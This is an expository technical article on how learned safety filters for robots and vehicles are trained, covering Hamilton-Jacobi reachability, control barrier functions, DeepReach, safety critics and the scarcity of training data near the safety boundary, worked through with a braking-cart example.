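# How learned safety filters get training data about safety-critical states in high-dimensional systems

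## What a safety filter is and what it has to learn

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes before the machine carries it out. It passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action. The controller can be a planning program, a neural network or a person at a steering wheel. Engineers have fitted such filters to automated cars, drones and legged robots. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes their appeal as letting engineers design the filter without considering the task and the controller without considering safety. It also shows that a perfect filter exists in principle, one that overrides only actions that would make a later failure unavoidable. Nobody can compute this filter for most robots of practical interest, so engineers approximate it, often with a trained neural network when the machine is complicated.

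Foresight is difficult because an action can violate no safety constraint when the machine takes it and still lead to a state from which no later action avoids failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same concern to conversational AI. In its example, an assistant should specify a microwave-safe bowl in its answer, before the user heats the wrong one.

### A cart and a wall

Any filter depends on four things: the state (the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment), the dynamics (the rule by which the state changes), the limits on the control, and the constraint that the system must never violate. A cart on a straight track shows how they interact. Its state is its distance p from a wall, in metres, and its velocity v, which is negative when the cart moves toward the wall. The dynamics are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, where the control u is an acceleration between −1 and 1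 m/s². The wall is at p = 0, so the constraint is p ≥ 0, and the failure set, meaning the states that already violate the constraint, is p < 0.

Suppose the cart is approaching the wall and brakes as hard as it can, with u = 1. Its speed drops by 1 m/s every second, so it stops after |v| seconds. Its average speed over that time is |v|/2, so it travels v²/2 metres. An approaching cart can therefore stay clear of the wall only if p is at least v²/2. A cart that is standing still or moving away needs only p ≥ 0. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works the same example for an arbitrary acceleration limit ū, where the braking distance is v²/(2ū).

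Two carts moving towards the wall at 1 m/s and 2 m/s, each one metre away from it, currently satisfy the constraint by the same margin, but only the slower cart is safe. It needs half a metre to stop. The faster cart needs two metres, so even at full braking it hits the wall about 0.6 seconds later at 1.4 m/s.

The safe set is the set of states from which some control keeps the system out of the failure set over the period considered. Its complement, the backward reachable tube, contains the failure set and the states that have not failed yet but from which no control can prevent failure. The safety boundary separates the two, and for an approaching cart it is the parabola p = v²/2. A cart exactly on the parabola must brake fully and immediately to avoid failure, whereas a cart well inside the safe set can safely take nearly any action for the moment.

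Finding some safe set is easy. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves stays collision-free in a static environment, though such a robot may not be useful. The aim is to find the largest safe set, since a filter that treats recoverable states as doomed restricts the controller unnecessarily, while the opposite error can lead to a crash.

### The safety value function

A yes-or-no label for each state is awkward to compute and gives no direction in which to steer. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of optimal control, replaces the label with a number. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to failure at state x, negative inside the failure set; for the cart, ℓ = p. The safety value function is the smallest margin along the best possible future trajectory:

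V(x, t) = max over controls of ( min over times s from t to T of ℓ(x(s)) )

Here T is the end of the period considered. The value is positive for safe states, negative for doomed states, and zero on the safety boundary. Over a long period, the cart's value is p − v²/2 when the cart is moving toward the wall and p otherwise, so the two carts above have values of +0.5 and −1.

The value depends on the time remaining. With half a second left, the faster cart has a value of +0.125 because it cannot reach the wall in that time. If the period is too short, a state can count as safe even though failure is unavoidable later. If wind, model error or another vehicle also affects the system, the definition takes the worst case over these disturbances, which may depend on past and present control inputs but not future ones.

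The value function solves a partial differential equation with an added inequality, the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

At time T, no time remains, so the value is the present margin. The term ℓ − V is never negative, because the worst moment of a trajectory cannot be better than its first moment. H, the Hamiltonian, is the largest value of ∇V · f(x, u) over the allowed controls, where f is the dynamics. It measures how fast the best control can raise the value by moving the state. As long as the worst moment still lies ahead, the value stays constant along the best trajectory, so ∂V/∂t + H is zero. When the worst moment is now, V equals ℓ, so ℓ − V is zero. Setting the minimum of the two terms to zero covers both cases.

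The cart example confirms this. Its Hamiltonian is v · ∂V/∂p + |∂V/∂v|, because the best u is +1 when ∂V/∂v is positive and −1 when it is negative. For an approaching cart, V = p − v²/2 gives ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = |v|, so H = v + |v| = 0, as required. Because ∂V/∂v is positive, the best action is u = 1, full braking. V therefore determines both whether a state is safe and which emergency action to take.

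The classical way to solve the inequality is to lay a grid over the state space and work backward from T. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of this method and its main weakness, which is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 101 points per axis, the cart needs about ten thousand grid points at every time step, a system with three variables needs about a million, and one with six needs about a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. Realistic models easily exceed that limit. For example, the racing-car model in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) has eight, including sideslip, yaw rate and wheel torque.

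### From a value to an action

The simplest filter built on V is a switch. It allows the proposed action if that action leads to a state with nonnegative value, and otherwise substitutes the emergency action. This leaves the controller as much freedom as possible, but it tends to produce jerky motion at the boundary, where the system alternates between coasting and full braking. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) regards this as a particular problem when a person is driving, because the correction arrives at the last moment and takes no account of what the driver was trying to do.

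Control barrier functions give a smoother alternative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present them as the counterpart, for safety, of the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove stability. A control barrier function h is nonnegative on a set that contains no failure states, and at every state some allowed control must satisfy

∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, in practice usually γh with a constant γ > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary, where h is large, h may fall quickly; at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross. The filter then solves a small optimization problem at each control step:

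minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the allowed u, subject to ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

For most mechanical systems, the control enters the dynamics linearly. If the limits on the control are also linear, the filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at the rate the controller runs.

The cart's value function happens to be smooth, so it can serve as h. For an approaching cart, the condition is u ≥ 1 − γh/|v|. With γ = 1, a cart one metre from the wall at 1 m/s has h = 0.5 and must brake with at least u = 0.5. If the controller proposes coasting, the filter applies exactly 0.5. Three metres out at the same speed, the filter permits every action. On the parabola, the condition requires u = 1. For a cart that can no longer stop in time, it requires more braking than the cart has, so the quadratic program has no solution. Derajić describes the usual remedy, a penalized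 slack variable that lets the program violate the condition when it must, but the safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero.

A usable barrier has to encode the braking distance, so the cart's position alone, h = p, does not work. The rate of change of p is v, which does not contain u, so at any given moment the filter cannot change whether the condition holds. With 3 metres left and a speed of 3 m/s, the condition still holds for γ = 1, although the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop. For a complicated machine, nobody can write down the braking distance by inspection, and barriers designed by hand typically cover a smaller set than the true safe set.

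Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, joined the two ideas. Their starting point was a drawback of the plain value function. Its optimal controller never lets the value fall, and for the cart that means never starting to move toward the wall. Their control barrier value function builds the permitted fall into the definition:

B(x, t) = max over controls of ( min over times s from t to T of e^(γ(s−t)) ℓ(x(s)) )

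The exponential factor is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of any margin, and B is nonnegative on exactly the same safe set as V. Inside that set, B differs from V because later margins weigh more, so a gentle approach does not reduce B below the present margin. With γ = 1, a cart one metre out at 0.5 m/s has B = 1, its full present margin, where V is 0.875. The variational inequality adds the term γB to ∂B/∂t + H. Choi and colleagues proved that the corresponding quadratic program has a solution wherever B has a gradient. They tested it on a system much like the cart, with accelerations up to 0.5 and a disturbance of up to 0.2 on the velocity. Larger values of γ let the system come closer to the boundary, and at γ = 0.5 it reached a target while staying safe. However, they computed B on a grid, so the limit on dimension remained.

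### Training on the residual: DeepReach

Instead of storing V at a trillion grid points, one can train a neural network to output it. Learned filters fall into three families, which differ mainly in the data they train on.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains the network on the variational inequality itself. The network takes a state and a time and returns a candidate value. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate ∂V/∂t and ∇V exactly and substitute them into the inequality. The residual is the amount by which the result differs from zero, and each state and time at which training evaluates it is a collocation point. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the residual at many such points, together with the error in the condition V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

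A collocation point is very easy to obtain because it needs no label or simulated trajectory, only a formula for the dynamics and a way to maximize the Hamiltonian. But a small residual does not make a solution correct. A network that returns the same number everywhere, lower than every margin in the region, has zero residual at every point because all its derivatives vanish and ℓ − V stays positive. If that number is negative, the network classifies every state in the region as one from which failure is unavoidable. All the information that identifies the correct solution enters at the final time and has to propagate backward from there.

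Bansal and Tomlin therefore used a time curriculum. They first trained the network on the final time alone, for 10,000 iterations in their basic example, and then widened the time window backward over another 100,000. They drew 65,000 states uniformly at random. They used sine activation functions because the method depends on accurate derivatives, and networks with the usual activations had errors about ten times larger.

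Bansal and Tomlin tested the method on a pursuit game between two vehicles, which has three state variables and a known solution. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the learned tube was wrong on 0.43% of the volume. Posing the same game with six variables raised the training time to only 17 hours and left the error about the same. This is encouraging, but the test was favorable because the six-variable problem contains a three-variable one. A nine-variable game with three vehicles had no reference solution, so they simulated trajectories and showed that the network had identified states in which the pursuer can force the two evaders into each other, which a pair-by-pair analysis misses. They do not expect the method to avoid the growth in computation with dimension in general, but suggest that common robots may have value functions with a simpler underlying structure.

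Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024) introduced a later variant, which other work builds on, in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*. They wrote the value as ℓ(x) + (T − t) · O(x, t), where O is the network's output. At t = T the second term is zero, so the final condition holds whatever the network outputs, and training only has to reduce the residual. They measured the recovered volume, the share of the state space that still counts as safe after a statistical test has corrected the learned value. It rose from 41% to 61% for a bicycle-like robot among obstacles, and from 62% to 69% for several aircraft avoiding one another. Both methods trained on 65,000 uniformly drawn points per iteration, so the gain did not come from better data. This matters for any claim that a new sampling scheme improves a filter, because changing the form of the network can change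 the recovered volume by as much.

Uniform points are cheap, but as Dallas and colleagues observe, the trajectories that barely avoid a violation are rare among them.

### Barrier functions from labelled states

The second family trains a network directly as a control barrier function. The designer supplies states labeled safe or unsafe, and the training loss penalizes the network when its output is negative on a safe state, when its output is nonnegative on an unsafe state, and when no allowed control meets the barrier condition at a sampled state. Hsu and colleagues describe methods of this type and a related method that learns a barrier from expert demonstrations.

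The filter needs correctly labelled states to learn from. Labelling a state safe because it satisfies the constraint now would include the cart moving at 2 m/s one metre from the wall. No allowed braking can save that cart, so the barrier condition cannot hold there, and the terms of the loss would conflict. A correct label has to account for the future, so someone must already have solved the reachability problem at that state, at least approximately. Expert demonstrations avoid this calculation, but they show only states from which the expert recovered, so they provide no examples of states from which recovery is impossible.

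Derajić uses numerical values of V from grid solutions of small problems as labels, rather than just marking states safe or unsafe. These values also indicate how close a state is to the boundary of the safe set. One of Derajić's training losses gives extra weight to states whose value is near zero, since an error there moves the boundary, while an equal error deep in the safe set changes no decision. Because V never exceeds the margin ℓ, several of the networks learn only the difference between them, which the architecture forces to be nonnegative, and subtract it from ℓ. Even a very inaccurate network of this kind cannot classify a state inside the failure set as safe, but it can still misclassify states outside that set from which failure is unavoidable.

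### Safety critics from transitions

Both approaches so far normally need the equations of motion. Reinforcement learning does without them and needs only a system, real or simulated, that accepts an action and returns the next state. Its unit of data is the transition: a state x, an action u, the state x′ that followed, and the margin ℓ(x). In discrete time the value function satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

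V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }

so the value of a state is either its present margin or the best value available one step later, whichever is smaller. A safety critic is a network that estimates this quantity for each pair of state and action. As *CrossSafe* (2026) sets out, training usually pairs the critic with an actor, a second network that proposes the safest action. The critic moves its estimate for (x, u) toward the right-hand side of the equation, computed with its own current estimate at x′.

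In this form the procedure can fail, for a reason that DeepReach has already shown. Any constant below the smallest margin also solves the equation, and repeated updates need not lead away from it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains the remedy that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, a discount factor β between 0 and 1. With positive values meaning safe, it reads

V(x) = (1 − β) ℓ(x) + β min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }

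The first term ties the value to the actual margin at every state, which rules out the false constant solutions and makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. That solution approaches the true value function as β approaches 1, but it is optimistic when β is below 1. One can read β as the probability that the episode continues, so the value of a doomed state also reflects the time before its crash and may be positive if the crash is far enough away.

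The choice of margin affects how much a critic learns from each transition. Some critics learn from a binary signal, failure or no failure, and Hsu and colleagues note that these converge slowly and learn only from failures. A continuous margin lets the critic learn from near misses as well. Still, the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the need for many samples as a main limitation, especially when the system is learning in the real world and can make only a few attempts.

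A critic can be trained without knowing the system's equations. Oh and colleagues trained one in Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing simulator whose equations they treated as unknown, and then tested the resulting filter with 83 human drivers. The filter applies the barrier condition by comparing the critic's estimate for the driver's action with the value of the current state, so it needs no equations either. Like the other learned filters, it comes without a guarantee, and developers have to test it statistically after training. Unlike collocation points, the critic's training data also depend on how the system behaves during collection. A cart that always brakes early produces many transitions from the middle of the safe set and almost none from the parabola.

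## Why informative states are rare

Data near the safety boundary are scarce for four reasons. The region around the boundary may fill only a small part of the state space. A competent controller rarely enters it. Nobody knows where it lies until the safety problem is solved. Finding out whether a state in that region is recoverable requires a search over future controls. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, sampling more random points does not reduce the search needed to label each one.

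### Volume and coverage

Suppose the cart's states are drawn uniformly from positions between 0 and 2 metres and velocities between −2 and 2 m/s, a rectangle with an area of 8. The doomed states lie below the braking curve p = v²/2 on the approaching side. Their area is the integral of v²/2 from −2 to 0, which is 4/3, so one sixth of the states are doomed. About 2.4% of the states lie within 0.05 metres of the curve, measured in position. A DeepReach batch of 65,000 uniform points contains roughly 1,500 of these, which is plenty for one cart.

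Now take k independent carts, each facing its own wall, so that the state has 2k variables. If a crash by any cart counts as failure, a state is safe only when every cart is safe. The safe share is then (5/6)^k, which is 16% for ten carts and 2.6% for twenty, so in most uniformly sampled states at least one cart can no longer stop in time. The region near the boundary shrinks more slowly than the safe set. With ten carts, about 4.6% of states have some cart within 0.05 metres of its braking curve and no cart more than 0.05 metres past its own, which is a larger share than for a single cart. With twenty carts, the share is 1.5%.

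If failure requires all k carts to crash, the share of doomed states is (1/6)^k. For five carts, that is about 0.013%, or about eight states in a batch of 65,000. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves a general version of this result. When an event requires a rare input of probability δ and then a rare response of probability ε, the expected number of samples before it first occurs grows at least as fast as 1/(δε). The paper's example is a truck with a trailer that has to pass through a narrow corridor and finish within a tight tolerance. Narrowing the corridor or the tolerance multiplies the number of samples needed.

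Getting some samples near the boundary is much easier than covering it. A common quadrotor model has 13 dimensions. A flat boundary across a 13-dimensional unit cube has 12 dimensions, and a grid on it with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 10^12 points. A DeepReach run that draws 65,000 new points at each of 100,000 steps uses 6.5 billion points. If 2.4% of them fell near the boundary, there would be about 150 million, several thousand times fewer than the grid needs.

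That calculation assumes that each point is informative only about its immediate surroundings, which is often far too pessimistic. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, state the assumption behind such counts, that approximating a function of d variables to within ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations if one knows only that its slope is bounded. Knowing more can greatly reduce the count. If the 13-dimensional boundary is known to be flat, 13 exact points in general position determine it. If it is known to be the zero set of a quadratic function, which has 105 coefficients, on the order of a hundred points are enough. If a crash by any cart counts as failure, the value function of the ten carts is the smallest of ten copies of one two-variable function, and a learner that used this structure would need no more data than for one cart.

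Neural networks can sometimes discover helpful structure in a system without being given it. Liu and Feng point to networks that compress high-dimensional data into a few numbers, and Bansal and Tomlin suspected that the value functions of common robots are simpler than the robots' state dimension suggests. The number of state variables alone therefore does not determine how much data a filter needs. It is usually hard to know in advance whether a particular machine has such structure.

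### Controllers that stay away from the boundary

When the data come from a running system, the controller determines which states appear. Suppose the cart's controller always brakes at half strength, starting two metres from the wall at 1.4 m/s. At speed |v|, the cart's distance from the wall is v², twice what full braking would require, so the gap to the braking curve is v²/2, or half a metre at 1 m/s. The gap drops below 0.05 metres only once the cart has slowed to about 0.3 m/s. Even a thousand such runs would contain no states near the braking curve at higher speeds.

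Informative states are also rare in human driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) put the crash probability of an average US driver at about 1.9 × 10^−6 per mile. Simulators do not automatically help, because they almost always randomize physical parameters independently of one another, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe of traffic simulators in *Simulating the Unseen*. As a result, dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road with late braking and poor visibility, do not occur realistically or at a rate the user can control.

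### An unmapped boundary and expensive labels

Engineers could concentrate samples near the boundary if they knew where it was. A formula gives the boundary for the cart, but for the eight-variable racing car of Dallas and colleagues, training is supposed to find it.

Researchers who estimate the probabilities of rare events face a similar circular problem. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that plain random sampling of a very unlikely event will more often than not produce no hits, so the estimated probability is zero. A method that learns where to sample also struggles, because without hits it has almost nothing to learn from. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem.

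Knowing roughly where the event occurs can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Importance sampling draws from a distribution shifted toward the event, then reweights the results to remove the bias. According to *Safe Start*, the number of samples that importance sampling and related techniques require depends, in favorable cases, only on the logarithm of the event's probability. But a badly chosen shift can give the estimate infinite variance even when plain sampling would have finite variance.

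Even when a sampler lands near the boundary, nothing visible in the state shows it. Traffic engineers often use time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, as a warning measure. A cart one metre from a wall at 1 m/s and a cart three metres away at 3 m/s both have a time to collision of one second. The slower cart can stop in half a metre, but the faster one needs 4.5 metres, so it will hit the wall. Li and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds signal danger, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

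A state's correct label depends on the best control available from then on. A cart moving at 1.4 m/s, 0.98 metres from the wall, is exactly on the braking curve and needs 1.4 seconds to stop. If that time is divided into ten equal steps, and the cart can brake fully, coast or accelerate fully in each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences. Only braking at every step keeps the cart out of the wall. A random search would almost certainly miss that sequence and wrongly label the state as doomed.

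Labeling a state doomed also takes more proof than labeling it recoverable. One successful trajectory proves that a state is recoverable over the simulated period, but a doomed label requires ruling out every possible sequence of controls, and a failed trajectory rules out only one. Few sequences succeed close to the boundary, so labels there, where the filter needs them, take the most work and are the most likely to be wrong.

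### Low loss, wrong boundary

Training on the residual requires no labels, but a region still influences training in proportion to its volume, because the loss is an average over uniformly drawn points. For example, a network whose residual is 1 on a thousandth of the points and zero elsewhere has an average loss of 0.001. A network with a residual of 0.002 at every point has twice the loss, although its largest residual is 500 times smaller. Minimizing the average loss still favors the first network, even if its errors lie along the safety boundary.

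Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) report this kind of failure in practice in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. The learned value can be far from the true one even when the training loss is low. They attribute the poor solutions to the weak learning signal from the residual alone.

Errors also spread backward through time, because accuracy at early times depends on accuracy at later ones. A cart that starts one metre from the wall at 2 m/s and brakes fully is 0.125 metres from the wall half a second later, still moving at 1.5 m/s. Both states have a value of −1, since the value stays constant along the best trajectory until the worst moment. If the network wrongly assigns +0.1 to the later state and satisfies the equation exactly along the trajectory, it must also assign +0.1 to the earlier state, so a cart that is certain to crash counts as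 safe. The residual is zero along the path by which the error spread and large only in the small region where the error first entered.

DeepReach's time curriculum, which trains the final moments first, makes this less likely, but it does not correct a late error hidden by a low average.

Methods that train on dynamic-programming targets are sensitive to worst-case errors too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, divide the period into time slices and train them backward, using each finished slice to compute targets for the one before it. They cite a standard bound for repeated approximate updates. If every update is wrong by at most δ at any state, and the controls are otherwise the best ones for the learned value, the value that the resulting controller achieves can fall short of the optimum by up to

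2βδ / (1 − β)²

where β, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which an exact update shrinks errors. For β = 0.9 the bound is 180δ. Actual errors may be much smaller, but δ is the largest error anywhere, and a small average error does not control it. Lee and colleagues add that uniform sampling in high dimensions puts too few points near the boundary to learn it accurately.

### What convergence theory promises

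In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) analyzed a version of DeepReach with a stricter loss, which uses the largest residual at any state and time and the largest error in the final condition instead of averages. Hofgard proved that networks exist that make this loss arbitrarily small. A second theorem, more useful for training, is that if the loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, the networks converge uniformly to the true value function, so the largest error in any bounded region also goes to zero. The constant network with zero residual is not a counterexample, because it violates the final condition.

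The theorem does not give a sample count or show that gradient descent will reach a low loss. It also gives no rate at which the error falls as the loss falls, which Hofgard leaves to future work. It assumes that one can measure the largest residual to any desired accuracy, but a finite sample gives only a lower bound because the worst point may lie between the samples. Without some knowledge of how quickly the residual can vary, ruling this out requires the covering calculation again.

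The proof also requires the value function to be differentiable everywhere, with well-behaved gradients. This holds for one cart but not for two if either cart crashing counts as failure, because the value is then the smaller of two functions and has a kink wherever they are equal. The proof does not yet extend to such cases, although Hofgard considers the assumption harmless in many applications, including the paper's collision-avoidance problem.

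Most importantly for sampling, standard DeepReach minimizes an average, which the theorem does not cover. Hofgard cites research on related equations suggesting that driving the average residual to zero may not lead to the true solution. Feng, Qiu and Bansal cite the theory as showing that DeepReach methods recover the exact solution when the training loss goes to zero, but the theory shows this for the worst-case loss, and they train on a different one.

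Hofgard's experiment used the three-variable pursuit game, for which Bansal and Tomlin had reported a very small error by volume. After 100,000 steps of pretraining, which took about 16 hours, the model was noticeably less accurate where the two aircraft fly straight at each other, and its boundary there was visibly wrong. Another 1,000 steps with the worst-case loss, which took about five minutes, moved the boundary closer to the true one and reduced the maximum error. Over 10,000 steps the maximum error kept falling, though training became slightly less stable.

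This is one small problem, and Hofgard compared the final model with the model before the extra training, not with one given the same extra training on the old loss. The result is still informative because billions of uniform points densely cover a space with only three variables. A shortage of data near the boundary is therefore unlikely to explain the error. The way the loss combined the points is a more likely cause.

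### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives a more general account of why rare data are hard to learn from, tracing the difficulty to the combination of rare safety-critical events and a very large number of variables. The 2022 version contrasts the curse of rarity with the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth of a space as its number of variables increases. Liu and Feng are concerned that most available data contain very little information about the events of interest, so a network may learn little about safety even from a very large dataset. The problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because they produce fewer of the events they would have to learn from.

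Training estimates the gradient, the direction in which a training step adjusts the network's weights, by averaging over a batch of samples. Liu and Feng divide the data into critical samples, a share ρ of the total, and ordinary samples, which they assume contribute zero to the gradient on average. Individual ordinary samples still contribute to the estimate, and their contributions do not fully cancel in a finite batch.

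In a toy case, each sample pushes a weight by +1 or −1. Ordinary samples push either way with equal probability, while one sample in a thousand is critical and always pushes by +1. The average push is then 0.001. The noise in an average over n samples is about 1/√n, so it takes about a million samples for the signal to match the noise. Setting the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero leaves the average push unchanged but cuts the variance by a factor of a thousand, so about a thousand samples are enough. On average, only one of those thousand is critical, because removing the noise from ordinary samples doesn't make critical samples more common.

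Liu and Feng prove that, in general, using only critical samples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. If the squared size of a sample's gradient is also unrelated to whether the sample is critical, the variance with all data is at least 1/ρ times the variance with critical data alone. At ρ = 10^−6, that is a factor of at least a million. They describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ, so the bound grows only in proportion to 1/ρ.

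The added assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. They regard both assumptions as conveniences for the analysis. The timing matters for safety filters because this source of noise should fade as DeepReach's fit improves. A network that solves the reachability equation has zero residual at every ordinary state. In traffic, however, other drivers keep the outcomes random no matter how well the network has learned.

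Liu and Feng explained in the 2022 version of their paper that the set of critical samples should include both crashes and near misses, in which the vehicle avoided a crash, because learning requires examples of success as well as failure. The set should also exclude the uneventful early part of a crash trajectory. In reachability terms, the useful samples lie close to the safety boundary, on both sides of it. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a statistical analysis, arguing that high-risk near misses reduce the variance of crash-probability estimates without requiring more crashes.

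Feng, Sun and colleagues had already tested the idea by training a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car in simulation, with a reward of 20 whenever the car crashed and zero otherwise. One version learned from all the data, and the other learned only from the critical states, which meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps and 80.5% of the episodes entirely. The version trained on all the data never improved, while the one trained on critical states learned to cause crashes.

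The two versions differed only in their data, so this is good evidence that ordinary data can obscure the useful signal. But the network was learning to attack a car, which is a different task from learning a safety boundary. The experiment also needed an existing measure of criticality, in this case a deliberately generous estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. For other systems, Feng, Sun and colleagues suggest computing this measure with reachability methods, but a designer who is still trying to learn the reachability solution can't compute it that way. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) approach the identification problem by training a predictor of criticality in stages, with a denser dataset at each stage.

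*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a later paper published by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, examines the same difficulty without discussing Liu and Feng's work. In its analysis, the training needed rises more steeply as cases become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a small network and a dataset in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, one of which appears at random in the data. The rest are many different rare cases, each with a definite answer. Over T training steps, the signal from a rare case of probability p grows as pT, while the random answers to the common examples produce noise that grows as √(T/d), where d is the input dimension. Learning the rare case therefore takes about 1/(d·p²) steps. With d = 1,000 and p = 10^−5, that is ten million steps, in which the case appears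 a hundred times. A case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps.

Liu and Feng consider it inessential whether the distribution of rare events has a long tail, but in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model the tail determines how fast the error falls. With a heavy enough tail, it falls only as T^−0.1. The difference comes largely from how they treat rare events. Liu and Feng group them into a single class with one probability, while Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua model many separate cases, and the network has to learn the answer to each one. A safety boundary could resemble either. If it is smooth, data from one stretch help with the next, so the single class is the better description. If it is irregular, it is closer to a long list of separate cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's result comes from a network with one hidden layer and data built for the proof, so its exponents are not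 predictions for a real filter.

In a companion article, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) object to average loss in much the same way as Hofgard. Their example is a motorcyclist lying in the road. If this occurs with probability p and the system fails every time, the failure adds only about p to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. They propose minimizing the worst average loss over many variations of the same scenario, because if training minimized the worst single error, one mislabelled example could dominate it. Residual training uses no labels, so it needs this protection less, but it still needs a way to find the states where the error is largest.

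## Labelling states by short-horizon optimization

Bansal and Tomlin originally trained DeepReach without labels, partly because labels for the value function are hard to generate in high dimensions. Computing the value exactly at every state is infeasible, but approximating it at one chosen state takes little compute. The value is the smallest margin along the best future trajectory, so a computer can simulate many trajectories from that state and use the smallest margin along the best one.

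Feng, Qiu and Bansal built MPC-guided DeepReach on this idea. MPC stands for model predictive control, which normally controls a machine by optimizing a simulated trajectory over a short horizon, applying its first action and then optimizing again. MPC-guided DeepReach only scores the simulated trajectory and uses the score as a training label.

### How a state gets its label

The algorithm draws a state and a starting time uniformly at random and begins with a nominal control sequence, one control for every 0.02 seconds. In each of ten rounds it makes 100 sequences by adding Gaussian noise to the nominal one, simulates them all, and records the smallest margin along each trajectory. The sequence with the largest recorded margin becomes the nominal sequence for the next round. After 1,000 simulated trajectories, the best score is the label:

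V̂(x, t) = max over the sequences tried of ( min over the time steps of ℓ )

This is the definition of the safety value function, except that the maximum covers only the sequences tried and the minimum covers only the simulated time steps.

The search is practical because each round builds on the best sequence so far. Guessing whole sequences from scratch would almost never produce uninterrupted full braking, but the rounds can approach it gradually because braking slightly harder raises the score even if the simulated cart still hits the wall. One of the 100 sequences is always the unperturbed nominal one, so the score cannot fall from one round to the next.

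When the cart is 0.7 metres from the wall and approaching at 1 m/s, full braking stops it in 0.5 metres, so a search that finds full braking correctly labels the state +0.2. Half braking takes a full metre, so a search that finds nothing better returns −0.3 and wrongly labels the state unsafe. A poor search cannot label an unsafe state safe, because the cart could actually follow every simulated trajectory, so no score can exceed the best achievable one.

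A fairly good search gives the wrong sign only to states near the boundary. If the search finds only 95% of maximum braking, a cart at 1 m/s needs 0.526 metres to stop, so the label is wrong only for carts between 0.5 and 0.526 metres from the wall. At 2 m/s, the mislabelled band is about 0.1 metres wide.

Simulation error can make a label too low or too high, because each step moves the system at the speed it had when the step began. For a braking cart, this overstates the distance travelled, and the label of +0.2 comes out as +0.19. For a falling object, it understates the distance. An unpowered drone released from rest would fall 1.76 metres in 0.6 seconds, so one released at 1.75 metres hits the ground. In the simulation it falls only 1.71 metres, so it gets a false-safe label of about +0.04. Smaller time steps reduce this error but make each trajectory slower to simulate.

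One search can label many states. Half a second into full braking, the cart is 0.325 metres from the wall and moving at 0.5 m/s, and the smallest margin on the rest of its path is still 0.2 metres. The algorithm adds that state to the dataset with the label +0.2 and half a second less time remaining. It does the same for each state on the best trajectory up to the closest approach to failure. It stops there because later controls don't affect the score, so the search hasn't optimized them. In one of the tests below, 300 starting states produced about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

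### Combining labels with the residual

Training has three phases. For the first 20,000 steps, the network fits only the labels, which gives a rough estimate of the safe and unsafe regions. In the second phase, it learns from both labels and residuals. Each step uses 10,000 labels and 65,000 uniformly drawn collocation points, and the time window widens backward from the final time, as in DeepReach. The algorithm continually adjusts the weight on the label loss so that the two losses have about equal influence on the network.

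Labels for long time horizons are the least reliable, because a long control sequence is harder to optimize than a short one. The algorithm therefore computes a new set of labels each time the window widens by another 0.2 seconds. The search optimizes only 0.2 seconds of control and uses the network's value at the end of that stretch to account for everything later.

This makes the search much easier, but labels can now also mark unsafe states as safe. If the network wrongly gives a positive value to a state at the end of the 0.2 seconds from which failure is unavoidable, the error can carry over into the refreshed label, much as errors spread backward through time in residual training. The residual and the later labels have to correct such errors, since the search no longer can.

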